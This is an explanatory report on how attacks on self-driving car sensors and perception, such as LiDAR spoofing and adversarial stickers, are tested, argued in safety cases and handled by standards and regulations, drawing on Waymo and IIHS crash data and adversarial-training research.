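A remote assistant looking at the camera pictures may recognise that a ghost object in the LiDAR data is not there, but the one in Austin misjudged a real school bus without any attack. Jamming could also cut off the assistant, so the car must be able to stop without one. The false-alarm rate determines how many assistants a company needs. If each of the 360 daily alarms in the earlier example took three minutes, they would take 18 hours of staff time a day. At a rate of one false alarm in 100,000 checks, the total would be 180 hours. Someone who disrupted many cars on the same street could also make their requests for help arrive at once.

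Detection can even help an attacker who wants the car to stop, because crude interference that the software easily recognises will trigger the stop. The attacker then doesn't need to produce a convincing ghost object, and a more sensitive detector makes the attack easier.

A gentle response limits the harm. Suppose a driver is following the self-driving car at 20 m/s, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the self-driving car brakes at 8 m/s², the driver needs a gap of 38 metres to avoid hitting it. If it brakes at 3 m/s², the driver needs only 7 metres. Doubt about the car's own position is usually a reason to brake gently, but a probable pedestrian just ahead may justify braking harder.

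Even gentle braking can slow a car substantially if it lasts long enough. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores perception errors in driving data by the braking or steering they would require. One ghost object required braking of only 1.46 m/s², but it lasted 24 frames, long enough to reduce the car's speed by 17.5 m/s. In another case, a missed car ahead would have required braking of 10 m/s², the highest value on the paper's scale, although a gentle lane change would have avoided it. A monitor that can only brake might therefore respond too harshly to some errors.

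The rule for moving off again matters as much as the rule for stopping. If a stopped car has to wait until the interference ends, the attacker decides how long it stays there. If its unaffected sensors allow it to continue at 10 km/h, it can leave a 200-metre stretch of disrupted road in 72 seconds.

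## What tests and driving records can show

A company that fits its cars with checks and monitors still has to find out how safely the whole car drives. It can count crashes over many miles, but a fleet can drive for years without meeting a situation that someone could set up in an afternoon. Researchers and developers therefore also run tests that search for such situations.

### The rule of three

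Let *F* be the probability that a car has a fatal crash in any given mile. The probability that it drives *n* miles without one is

(1 − *F*)^*n* ≈ *e*^(−*Fn*).

A fleet with no deaths in *n* miles may be safe, or it may have been lucky. To rule out luck with 95% confidence, we look for the value of *F* that would give such a clean record only 5% of the time. Setting *e*^(−*Fn*) = 0.05 gives *Fn* = ln 20, or almost exactly 3, so the record shows that

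*F* < 3 / *n*.

This is the rule of three. It applies to any long series of independent trials without a failure, so 300 such trials show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, does this calculation for American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million miles, which a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected at the 2013 rate. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show an injury rate no worse than that of human drivers.

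Even a fleet that is safer than human drivers can easily fail this test. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one with a fifth of the human rate would have a 55% chance.

Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that at that pace it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to match the average American driver. The fleet then grew quickly, and by June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo.

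*Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a death during those miles. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so this one counts too. With one death, the required distance rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. That is probably too strict, because crashes often involve two vehicles, so typical human drivers are involved in fatal crashes at a higher rate per mile than the death rate. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to judge deaths separately.

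### Driverless fleet records

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo publishes a regularly updated comparison of its cars with human drivers. Its staff also published a peer-reviewed paper in 2025, which Waymo summarised by type of crash. The most useful outside check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body.

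| Source | Driverless miles | Human comparison | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's website | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Police-reported crashes in the same areas, adjusted for where the cars drive | 82% fewer injury crashes; 95% fewer with serious injury or death |
| Waymo's peer-reviewed paper | 56.7 million | Human benchmarks for 11 types of crash | 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes; 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections |
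| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | Human drivers in the same places and years | 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police; 81% fewer injury crashes |

Luck alone cannot explain these differences. The 95% reduction comes from comparing the 3 crashes with serious injury or death that Waymo's cars were in with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have been in over the same distance. A count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average of up to about 9 over that distance, which would still be a reduction of around 85%.

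The choice of comparison matters more. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that the car is safer than a careful driver. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles so far, and doesn't adjust for the time of day. None of the cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have criticised the data because the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, and CleanTechnica (2025) argues that proving safety across many environments will take billions of miles.

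IIHS examined 736 crashes from several companies and had to judge which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. It chose 22% of them. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco, but 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. It could not calculate rates for any other company because, although firms have to report crashes to the federal regulator, only Waymo volunteers its mileage, as Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) explains.

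### A rare fault that an attacker can repeat

These records cover situations that traffic happened to produce, whereas an attacker chooses one situation and repeats it. For example, a certain arrangement of objects beside the road might make a car swerve out of its lane nine times in ten, and cars might meet it by chance once in 100 million miles. In 271.3 million miles, a fleet would swerve for this reason two or three times on average, with about a 9% chance of never doing so. An attacker who rebuilt the arrangement on a street where 50 robotaxis pass each day would cause about 45 swerves a day, as many as chance would produce in five billion miles.

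In ordinary traffic,

failures per mile = *c* × *s*,

where *c* is how often cars meet the situation per mile and *s* is the share of those encounters in which they fail. The driving record reveals only the product. If cars met a different arrangement 100 times as often but failed in only 0.9% of encounters, the record would look the same, although that arrangement would be much less useful to an attacker.

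Testers have to stage the situation to measure *s*. By the rule of three, 300 staged encounters without a failure show that *s* is below 1%. A fleet would have to drive 30 billion miles to meet the situation 300 times by chance.

Crash records also leave out some of the harm that manipulation can do. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched its car. If the car braked for a ghost object and the driver behind swerved into a cyclist without touching the Waymo car, the crash would not count. The comparison would also leave out a prankster holding a car in the road for an hour. It would include a crash in which a driver hit the braking car from behind. Waymo's advantage in injury crashes is smallest in these front-to-rear crashes, at 48%, but the published totals don't show how many of them followed needless braking.

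### Scenarios and injected faults

In scenario testing, developers place the software in a particular traffic situation, usually in simulation, and vary the details. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. In this kind of test, Waymo also compares its software with a model of a sober person who is watching the hazard, which is a stricter standard than the average driver.

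Passing a simulated test shows that one version of the software can handle the versions of the scene that were tested, if the simulated road users behave realistically. Crashes between human drivers provide good examples of human mistakes, but not of attacks such as flooding a LiDAR with light, because those drivers weren't relying on LiDAR. The number of possible variations is also a problem, since six details with ten values each already give a million combinations. Even if three million randomly chosen variations produced no failures, that would show only that fewer than one in a million fails, and an attacker needs just one failure that he can reproduce. Tools such as PlanFuzz therefore use each result to move the next scene closer to a failure.

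Fault injection tests how a self-driving car responds to errors inside its system. Engineers might freeze a camera picture, discard some radar readings or add an offset to the car's position, then check whether the car still drives or stops safely. In two such tests, Zhang's team delayed LiDAR data by a second, and Shen's team inserted false positions into a real car's software in a car park.

Testers can put an error directly into a car's sensor data, which is easier than aiming a laser at a moving car. If the car stops safely, the result holds for anything that would produce the same error, whether an attacker or a loose cable. But a car that copes with a frozen picture may still respond badly to a false one that changes convincingly from frame to frame. A failed test also doesn't prove that an attack is practical, since an attacker may be unable to produce that error from outside the car.

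### Modelling the mistakes of perception

Simulating every laser pulse and camera pixel takes a lot of computing. A perception error model skips this step. It takes the true list of objects in a simulated scene, adds the kinds of mistake that real perception software makes, and passes the result to the planner:

perceived scene = true scene + error.

A useful model of detection errors makes them depend on distance, the type of object and whatever partly hides it. It must also reproduce the way missed detections cluster. If the model spreads them at random, the simulated car will seldom lose track of a pedestrian, and a planner could pass thousands of simulated drives but fail often on the road.

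Testers can make rare errors common in a simulation and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. Suppose a certain error occurs in one of every million real approaches to a crossing, but the simulator inserts it in one of every ten. If 10,000 simulated approaches include 1,000 with the error, and 500 of those end in a collision, each collision gets a weight of 0.000001 / 0.1 = 0.00001. The estimated collision rate is then 500 × 0.00001 / 10,000, or one in two million approaches. Innes and Ramamoorthy used this kind of sampling for emergency braking in 2023.

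One in two million is the right figure for accidents, but if an attacker can cause the error at will, the relevant figure is the 50% collision rate before it is weighted by how often the error occurs. Testers should therefore publish both figures.

The same year, Sadeghi and others searched directly for harmful errors and found some that scored well on standard measures of perception quality but still made the planner fail. A good average score for perception therefore does not guarantee safe driving. A planner that passes a test with an ordinary error model can cope with mistakes like those in the recordings used to build the model, but those recordings may contain no attacks. The test also does not check the sensors, and it requires a list of objects to alter, which an end-to-end system may not have.

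### An adversary that learns to cause crashes

Testers can also train a second program to look for failures. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a game between a driving program and an adversary in a traffic simulator. The car has to turn left across oncoming traffic, with no traffic signal to stop the other cars. Both programs use reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and repeat those that earn a reward.

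At each step, the adversary receives the correct data: the car's speed and heading, and the distance, direction and speed of the six nearest vehicles. It then alters these numbers, each by no more than a limit ε, and the driving program has to choose an acceleration from the altered version. To find the alteration δ, the adversary picks an acceleration that it wants the car to make and searches for the change that minimises

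(wanted acceleration − the driving program's response to *o* + δ)²,

where *o* is the correct data. This is a white-box attack because the search uses the driving program's own network.

The rewards at each step are

driving program: speed / maximum speed − *c*,

adversary: *c*,

where *c* is 1 if there is a collision and 0 otherwise. In many earlier studies, the adversary simply tried to reduce the driving program's reward. Under these rewards that would be a poor way to find crashes, because a collision itself costs the driving program one point, while holding the car still for two of the 30 steps could cost it two. An adversary paid only for collisions has no reason to settle for delay. It also adds up its reward over the whole turn, so it can make small changes early on that cause a crash several seconds later.

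The driving program trains against this adversary under two constraints. Its actions on correct data must have a low estimated risk of collision, and its actions on altered data must stay close to the actions it would take on correct data. Fan and colleagues compared it with other programs over 200 test runs. The table shows the share of turns completed without a collision for an ordinary learned program (SAC), the strongest earlier program trained to resist attacks (DARRL), and the new program (IGCARL).

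| Limit on each alteration | SAC | DARRL | IGCARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 96.0% |
| 0.03 | 35.4% | 57.3% | 74.5% |
| 0.05 | 6.5% | 68.2% | 87.2% |

The new training clearly helps against the larger alterations. The paper claims an improvement of at least 27.9%, but this is a relative figure for the bottom row, where success rose by 19 percentage points. With the smallest alterations, the new program did slightly worse than both others. The paper also concludes that the attacks have little influence on the program's decisions. That is hard to accept, because the program still crashed in about one turn in eight at the largest limit on alterations and one in four at the middle limit.

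Both of the programs trained to resist attacks did better when the adversary's limit was 0.05 than when it was 0.03. This is odd, because an adversary with the higher limit can still make every alteration allowed under the lower one, so the strongest possible attack on a given program can't become weaker as the limit rises. Either the researchers trained a separate program for each limit, or the adversary failed to find the best attack at 0.05. In the second case, 87.2% overstates how well the program would do against a better adversary.

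A test that checks one moment at a time can miss a serious weakness. TD3, another ordinary program, was the steadiest of the comparison programs when the researchers made small changes calculated for a single moment. Against the adversary that planned ahead, it completed only about 5% of its turns at the largest limit on the changes.

The adversary has full access to the driving program and can alter every number at every step, including the car's own speed, which makes it stronger than a person at the roadside. But it is weaker in another way, because it can only adjust the numbers for vehicles already in the data and so cannot test a hidden pedestrian or a large false shift in position. The study also covers only one manoeuvre. A series of turns without a collision shows that this adversary found no attack within its limits, whereas each collision gives developers a specific sequence of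 events they can use to fix the program. Even with no attack, the 200 turns completed without a collision show only that the collision rate is below 1.5% per turn.

### People attacking a real car

In a physical red-team test, people try to mislead a real car, usually on a closed road. This is the only method here that tests the whole chain, from the light or radio wave to the brakes, but many published trials test only part of it. When researchers hid a pedestrian from a LiDAR at 60 km/h, for instance, a human was driving the car.

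One repeatable success shows that an attack is possible on that car, but failures are much harder to interpret. The sticker tests on four car models had only three runs per combination. To show that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, the team would have needed about 300 failed runs for each of its 30 combinations, or 9,000 in all. Even then, the result would apply only to those stickers, speeds and lighting conditions, and another team might find a better attack.

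Red teams can get more from a limited number of runs if they first use simulation to find likely weaknesses, then focus the track trials on those. Testers who know how the defence works should also take part, because several attacks described earlier failed until someone redesigned them to get past the defence.

### From simulation to the road, and from one release to the next

A simulator can make an attack look harder or easier than it is. The FusionRipper attack barely moved the estimated position on an artificial recording without sensor noise, because the attack depended on that noise. A simulated attacker who aims perfectly at a moving car makes an attack look too easy. Testers can measure the difference by running the same cases in simulation and on a track. If a car fails in 2% of simulated encounters and 20% of track encounters, the simulation leaves out something important, though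 the comparison doesn't show what it is.

Software updates weaken old evidence in a similar way. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because separating them would leave too few for reliable comparisons. That is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but somebody planning an attack faces only the current release. Between March and June 2026, the fleet drove roughly 50 million miles, or about four million a week. A release used for eight weeks would cover about 32 million miles. With no deaths, those miles alone would show only that its death rate was less than about nine times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's report. Earlier miles are still useful evidence if the new software is similar to the old, but nobody can tell from the mileage how similar it is in the situation an attacker would choose.

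Staged tests are much easier to repeat. A company can keep every scene, injected fault and attack that has made its cars fail, and run them again before each release. This would show whether an old weakness had returned. It would not have revealed the school-bus fault introduced in Waymo's August 2025 release unless the collection already included a scene in which the car waits for a bus with its stop arm out, and the test ran long enough for the car to move off too soon.

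## Safety cases, standards and law

Even when test results are good, someone must judge whether the car is safe enough to use. Companies set out that judgement in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, explains that the new United Nations rules for self-driving cars emphasise a safety case instead of setting one performance figure that every car must reach. This flexibility is useful for dealing with manipulation, because nobody knows in advance how often people will attack the cars, but it also makes the result depend heavily on who checks the argument.

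### A safety case for one hazard

Suppose someone aims false laser pulses at a robotaxi, its LiDAR detects a ghost object, and the car brakes hard. The main danger is that a driver behind hits the robotaxi. The table outlines a safety case for this hazard, using an invented company and results.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On city streets at up to 50 km/h, fewer than one spoofing attempt in 500 leads to an injury through hard braking |
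| First supporting claim | Fewer than 2% of attempts make the car brake hard |
| Evidence | 150 staged attempts on a closed road, by testers who knew the defences, with no hard braking |
| Second supporting claim | At most 10% of such stops injure anyone |
| Evidence | Recorded speeds and gaps of following drivers, and simulated collisions |
| Third supporting claim | The defences do not make the car miss more real people |
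| Evidence | Staged encounters with pedestrians whom the camera can barely see, with the defences on and off |
| Assumptions | The attacker misleads only the LiDAR, has no better equipment than the testers, and meets the software release they tested |
| Strongest doubt | Someone may design a better attack |
| Triggers for revision | A new published attack on this LiDAR; a change to the sensors, perception or braking rules; more attempts or hard stops than expected |

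The 2% comes from the rule of three (3/150), and 2% of 10% is one in 500. The third supporting claim is needed because the company could easily satisfy the first by making the car ignore its LiDAR whenever the camera shows an empty road. The car would then stop braking for ghosts, but it might hit someone in dark clothes at night.

The main claim is about the risk per attempt, so to work out the risk per mile the company must also assume a rate of attempts. If it accepts one such injury in 100 million miles, it can tolerate 500 attempts over that distance. If it notices only half of them, it should reopen the case after counting 250. The threshold for hard stops should also allow for chance. If the true rate is 2%, there is a 33% chance of at least one hard stop in 20 attempts, so a single hard stop is a reason to investigate but does not refute the claim. Three or more in 20 would happen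 by chance less than 1% of the time.

The doubt about a better attack is harder to quantify, because the tests cover only the attacks that the testers tried. One fingerprinted LiDAR largely withstood the first flood of false pulses from Sato's team, but not their later adaptive attack. That attack hid objects instead of creating false ones, but a similar advance could invalidate the 2% figure without any change to the car. Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater, and an honest safety case lists the defeaters that its writers could not remove.

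### Waymo's case and its reviewers

Waymo described its approach in a 2023 paper, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*. The main claim is that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. Waymo sorts hazards into three layers, which cover the design of the vehicle and its software, how the car drives, and how the service is run. It updates the case as the system changes and separately assesses how far the evidence can be trusted.

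A ghost object could be a hazard in all three layers. The predictable timing of a LiDAR belongs to design, needlessly hard braking to driving behaviour, and a remote assistant's failure to recognise a ghost to operation. Such a hazard is less likely to be overlooked with Waymo's layers than with a list of crash types. But the paper explains the method without publishing the full case and its evidence, so readers can't tell how many spoofing attempts Waymo has staged, if any.

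Independent reviews have covered other parts of the evidence. The crash rates that IIHS calculated support the claim that Waymo's cars are safe in ordinary traffic, but they are little evidence of how the cars would respond to a laser. Exponent's engineers could see much more of how a robotaxi worked internally because they examined Cruise's data, but Cruise commissioned that review, and only after the San Francisco crash. The invented case above would need to be reviewed before deployment, and the reviewers would need to choose some of the attacks themselves.

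### Which standard covers a misleading sign

Five standards deal with different parts of the problem. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the first four, one of them jointly with SAE, and UL, an American safety organisation, publishes the fifth. When someone puts an adversarial sticker on a stop sign or projects a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, the camera still works, the software runs as designed, and nobody has broken into a computer.

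| Standard | Question it addresses | Misleading sign or projected image |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | What if a part fails or the electronics malfunction? | Outside its scope, since nothing has failed |
| ISO 21448 | Can the car be dangerous without a fault? | Covers the misreading, but excludes cybersecurity threats |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Who could attack the car's electronics, and how easily? | Covered if the company treats correct recognition as something to protect |
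| ISO/PAS 8800 | Is the AI safe enough for its task? | Covers the network's error |
| UL 4600 | Does the whole safety case hold together? | Calls for an argument about the hazard, but sets no pass mark |

A car's misreading of a sign naturally falls under ISO 21448, which deals with functional insufficiencies, such as a camera network that fails in low sun. The standard clearly covers a stop sign half hidden by snow, and probably one that a vandal has defaced for fun. However, it excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. If someone designed a sticker to mislead a car, the safety team could reasonably pass the problem to its cybersecurity colleagues, even though the sign might look the same as the vandalized one.

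The cybersecurity team might pass it back, because ISO/SAE 21434 is about protecting a vehicle's electronics and the sign belongs to the city. But the team could still treat correct sign recognition as an asset and rate the attack. One method in the standard rates attacks by the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, opportunity and equipment they require. Such a rating can go out of date quickly, because designing a pattern that works on a closed network takes great expertise but copying a published one takes almost none.

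ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers training data, the shortcomings of AI models and the argument that a model is safe, so it helps whichever team takes the problem on. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue sooner than a full standard. It is less useful against a bluffing pedestrian, because the network may have detected him correctly. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse, but mainly by people who use the car rather than by pedestrians.

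Responsibility for a misleading sign is therefore shared at best. UL 4600 gives a company the best chance of noticing the gap, because an assessor reviews the whole argument. The assessor may work for the same company but must be independent of the team that wrote the safety case. A simple precaution would be to list every form of manipulation in the safety case and name one person responsible for each, whether or not anyone can prove intent.

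*Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), a brief from the European Commission's science service, the JRC, similarly separates malfunctions in natural conditions from those an adversary causes. JRC staff put a sticker on a stop sign, and a recognition system classified the sign as the end of a speed limit. The brief warned that vehicle tests at the time treated the car as a black box and did not cover all the principles of trustworthy AI. The recognition system would have passed such a test if nobody had thought to include the sticker.

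### Which laws require an assessment

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The table compares the main legal regimes towards the end of 2026.

| Regime | Does the maker have to assess manipulation through sensors? | Who reviews the evidence? | What does the maker have to report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity | Yes for forged satellite signals and tampering with sensor readings; unclear for misleading signs | National approval authority or the test organisation it appoints | Results of its monitoring at least once a year, including new attacks |
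| UN rules on automated driving | Probably, where the manipulation is reasonably foreseeable | Approval authority under the UN Regulation; depends on national law under the parallel global rules | Safety performance in service |
| European Union | Yes for false and missed detections and foreseeable misuse by other road users; the definition does not name deliberate deception | National approval authority or its test organisation | Safety data from cars in use, plus the reports under Regulation 155 |
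| United Kingdom | Depends on rules still to come | Government, when it authorises a vehicle | Depends on the same rules |
| United States | No specific federal duty before sale | No federal approval; NHTSA can investigate afterwards | Certain crashes, and safety defects |
| China | The cybersecurity standard concentrates on connections, communications, updates and data | Government, with test laboratories | Accidents and operating data in pilot programmes |

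Regulation 155 is the only one of the UN rules in the table that is already in force. A maker needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for the way it manages cybersecurity, and a separate approval for each type of vehicle. An annex lists threats the maker has to consider. They include forged satellite messages and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as by using a magnet on a gearbox sensor. The annex does not list a sticker on a stop sign. The maker must also assess "any other relevant risk", and an authority could insist that this includes adversarial objects. But the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection against threats to electrical or electronic components, so a maker could argue that adversarial objects are not covered.

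### The new UN rules

The UN has two sets of rules on automated driving with different legal effects, though news reports described the rules as adopted in June 2026. The first set, draft UN Regulation 185, would let countries recognise one another's approvals. The United Nations (2026) explained in a notice dated 30 July that the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months. It therefore cannot take effect through this procedure before the end of January 2027.

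The second set, a global technical regulation, falls under a separate agreement that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member is expected to start bringing all or part of such a regulation into its own law. A member that decides it can't must explain why in writing. A vote in Geneva therefore doesn't immediately bind American companies.

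Both sets rely more on the maker's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle cybersecurity, describes the goal as preventing reasonably foreseeable and preventable deaths and injuries at least as well as a competent human driver would. Because attacks have been published, a maker would struggle to argue that spoofing was unforeseeable. It is less clear whether spoofing was preventable, and the comparison with a competent driver doesn't help settle this because a laser aimed at a LiDAR would not affect a human.

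Officials are still working out how to apply the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes a document that provides explanations and examples alongside the legal text. The document covers safety cases, the credibility of simulations and tests to confirm a maker's results, and a further draft is planned for September 2026. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* quotes its advocacy director as saying the rules should be seen as the start of an evolving framework, not as definitive validation of the technology.

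GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to change this guidance on cybersecurity reports. The earlier wording listed a "compromised" safety-relevant control unit (one of the car's computers) and a manipulated control channel. The proposal would delete the second item and replace the first with any identified threat to such a unit, so makers would have to report threats before anyone had carried them out. But a misleading sign can affect the car's decision without tampering with the control unit, so a company might still not report it as a cybersecurity issue. The company might have to report a resulting crash under the safety rules, but that report would not cover failed or harmless attempts.

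### Four national and regional regimes

The European Union's rules for approving driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), define operational safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise without a system fault. These hazards include false and missed detections, disturbances such as fog and shadows, and reasonably foreseeable misuse or errors by other road users. This definition is wider than that of ISO 21448 and could well cover the bluffing pedestrian or the cone on the bonnet. It arguably covers a calculated sticker too, because the sticker causes a false detection, but the text does not expressly mention an attacker.

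Under the same regulation, a risk is unreasonable if the overall level of risk is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A car that avoids many ordinary crashes could meet this test even if it were easy to manipulate in one particular way. An authority would have to examine that weakness separately, because the overall level would not reveal it.

The European Union limits most types of driverless vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began lifting the limit with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. If the car uses information from outside, such as from sensors in the car park, that information must be secure. The car must also enter a minimal risk condition immediately when it recognises misuse. This is a sensible response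 to a passenger who interferes with the controls, but a prankster could exploit it to block a ramp. The car need not stop for a brief position error if it then confirms that it is still within its permitted area.

The European Union's AI Act names adversarial examples among the attacks that high-risk AI systems must withstand, and this is the most explicit European wording on the subject. It does not apply directly to robotaxis because the Act leaves cars mainly to vehicle law, which lawmakers are supposed to adapt with the Act's requirements in mind.

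In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 holds self-driving cars to the standard of a careful and competent human driver and makes it an offence to give false safety information or withhold it. *UN automated driving regulation*, by the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that the Act still needs secondary legislation, guidance and regulatory processes. Until these exist, nobody can say how closely a British reviewer would have to examine sensor attacks. The government plans to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

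American makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, none of which is specific to self-driving software. States can add conditions, as California does with its permits. NHTSA (2026) asked the White House budget office to reinstate its crash-reporting requirement for three years, in a streamlined form focused on safety-critical information. The agency's list of possible chapters for new guidance includes safety cases, safety management and data reporting, according to GlobalAutoRegs, but no chapter title mentions cybersecurity or manipulation.

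NHTSA can still act after the fact. A weakness to attack can lead to a recall, as in 2015, when Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet. A misreading can also lead to one when no part is broken, as the smoke and flood recalls of 2026 showed. A car that a printed pattern reliably misled would have both problems. It would be hard to explain why that was not a safety defect, although the maker could argue that whoever put up the pattern was at fault.

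China told the UN working group in January 2026 that its regulation builds on the global draft with more detailed provisions. China's compulsory cybersecurity standard, GB 44495, has applied to new types of vehicle since the start of 2026. It prescribes technical tests, whereas Regulation 155 mostly leaves the choice of test to the maker and the authority. Prescribed tests are easier for a reviewer to check, but a list of tests designed around network connections may not cover a projected image of a pedestrian.

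### From recommendations to duties

In 2021 the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the Joint Research Centre recommended measures in five areas. Companies can still choose whether to adopt the measures that the law does not require.

Europe now requires checks throughout a vehicle's life, at least in general terms. Regulation 155 covers development, production and the years after production ends, but it does not expressly require tests with adversarial objects to be repeated on every new version of an AI model. Such a requirement would be closer to what Dede and colleagues wanted, which was for developers to assess the robustness of each model update and check the same situation before and after the update.

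In one attack scenario described by Dede and colleagues, somebody puts up a sign that resembles a stop sign but carries a different word. Cars stop for it, and staff who review the recordings mark each stop as a mistake. If this happens often enough, the company may train its next release to ignore the pattern, and the attacker can then alter real stop signs to match. The attacker exploits the company's process for correcting mistakes and doesn't need to break into its systems. Dede and colleagues thought that careful checking of the reported anomalies could easily catch the attack. Developers who revise a safety case after every incident likewise need to check whether someone staged the incident.

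Regulation 155 also requires makers to manage risks from their suppliers. The European amendment of 2026 extends the equivalent rule for safety management to any organisation involved in developing, manufacturing or deploying the driving system, including service providers. These rules matter when a company buys its LiDAR from one firm and a pre-trained network from another. Dede and colleagues warned that hidden weaknesses in such networks are hard to find.

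Their third area was designing AI security into the car together with ordinary cybersecurity. Their recommendations included systems that can at least detect sensor jamming. Regulation 155 contains a general duty to detect and prevent cyberattacks on vehicles. Whether this duty covers a bright light aimed at a camera depends on the same unsettled definition as in the sticker case.

Incident handling is partly mandatory. Makers must monitor attacks, respond to them and report to the authority, and the new UN rules add a recorder for data around safety-related events. Dede and colleagues also called for mandatory standards for reporting AI security incidents, in which they included any dangerous behaviour caused by an attack or by a failure in the machine-learning process. Their definition would cover a misleading sign more clearly than the proposed UN wording does. Practice drills for managers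 remain largely voluntary.

Their last area, expertise, is the hardest to turn into law. They recommended teams of car engineers, machine-learning specialists and security experts, and reviewers need the same mix of skills. An authority can demand a safety case even if no one on its staff could design an adaptive attack to test it.

Duties after sale also depend on the manufacturer staying in business. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in May 2026 Germany asked the UN working group how vehicles would remain safe if a manufacturer ceased operations and could no longer carry out these duties. A new attack could then require a revision to the safety case with no manufacturer left to make it.

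### What to tell reviewers and what to publish

A reviewer of the braking case needs to know which attacks the testers tried, how the defence works, what threshold makes the car brake and which tests the defence failed. An attacker would want the same information. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the defence should hold even if an attacker has this information, but few defences described in this literature fully meet that standard. Secrecy can therefore delay attackers, provided that people who could find the weakness first still have access to the evidence.

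Some parts of a safety case are riskier to publish than others. A company could publish its claim, the number of staged attempts, the share that failed, the assumptions and the triggers for revision. An attacker would learn little from knowing that 150 attempts had produced no hard braking. The exact braking threshold and the details of successful attacks would help them much more, so the company could share those only with reviewers bound by confidentiality. European law already treats a maker's detailed hazard analysis this way.

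The weakness of confidential review is that the public has to trust the reviewer. The test organisations that approval authorities appoint are often private companies, and the makers pay for their work. Publishing the reviewers' names, what they could examine and their unresolved objections would make their independence easier to judge without revealing any thresholds.

Researchers who find an attack face the same choice, and how long they should wait before publishing depends on how long the repair takes. Waymo repaired its school-bus software within weeks, so a delay of a few months would normally be enough for that kind of weakness. A LiDAR with predictable timing may need new hardware, and cars with the old sensor could stay on the road for years. Keeping the attack secret for that long would also hide it from other makers who were still choosing the same sensor. Researchers could warn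 the makers first, then publish the principle and the result but leave out the settings needed to repeat the attack.
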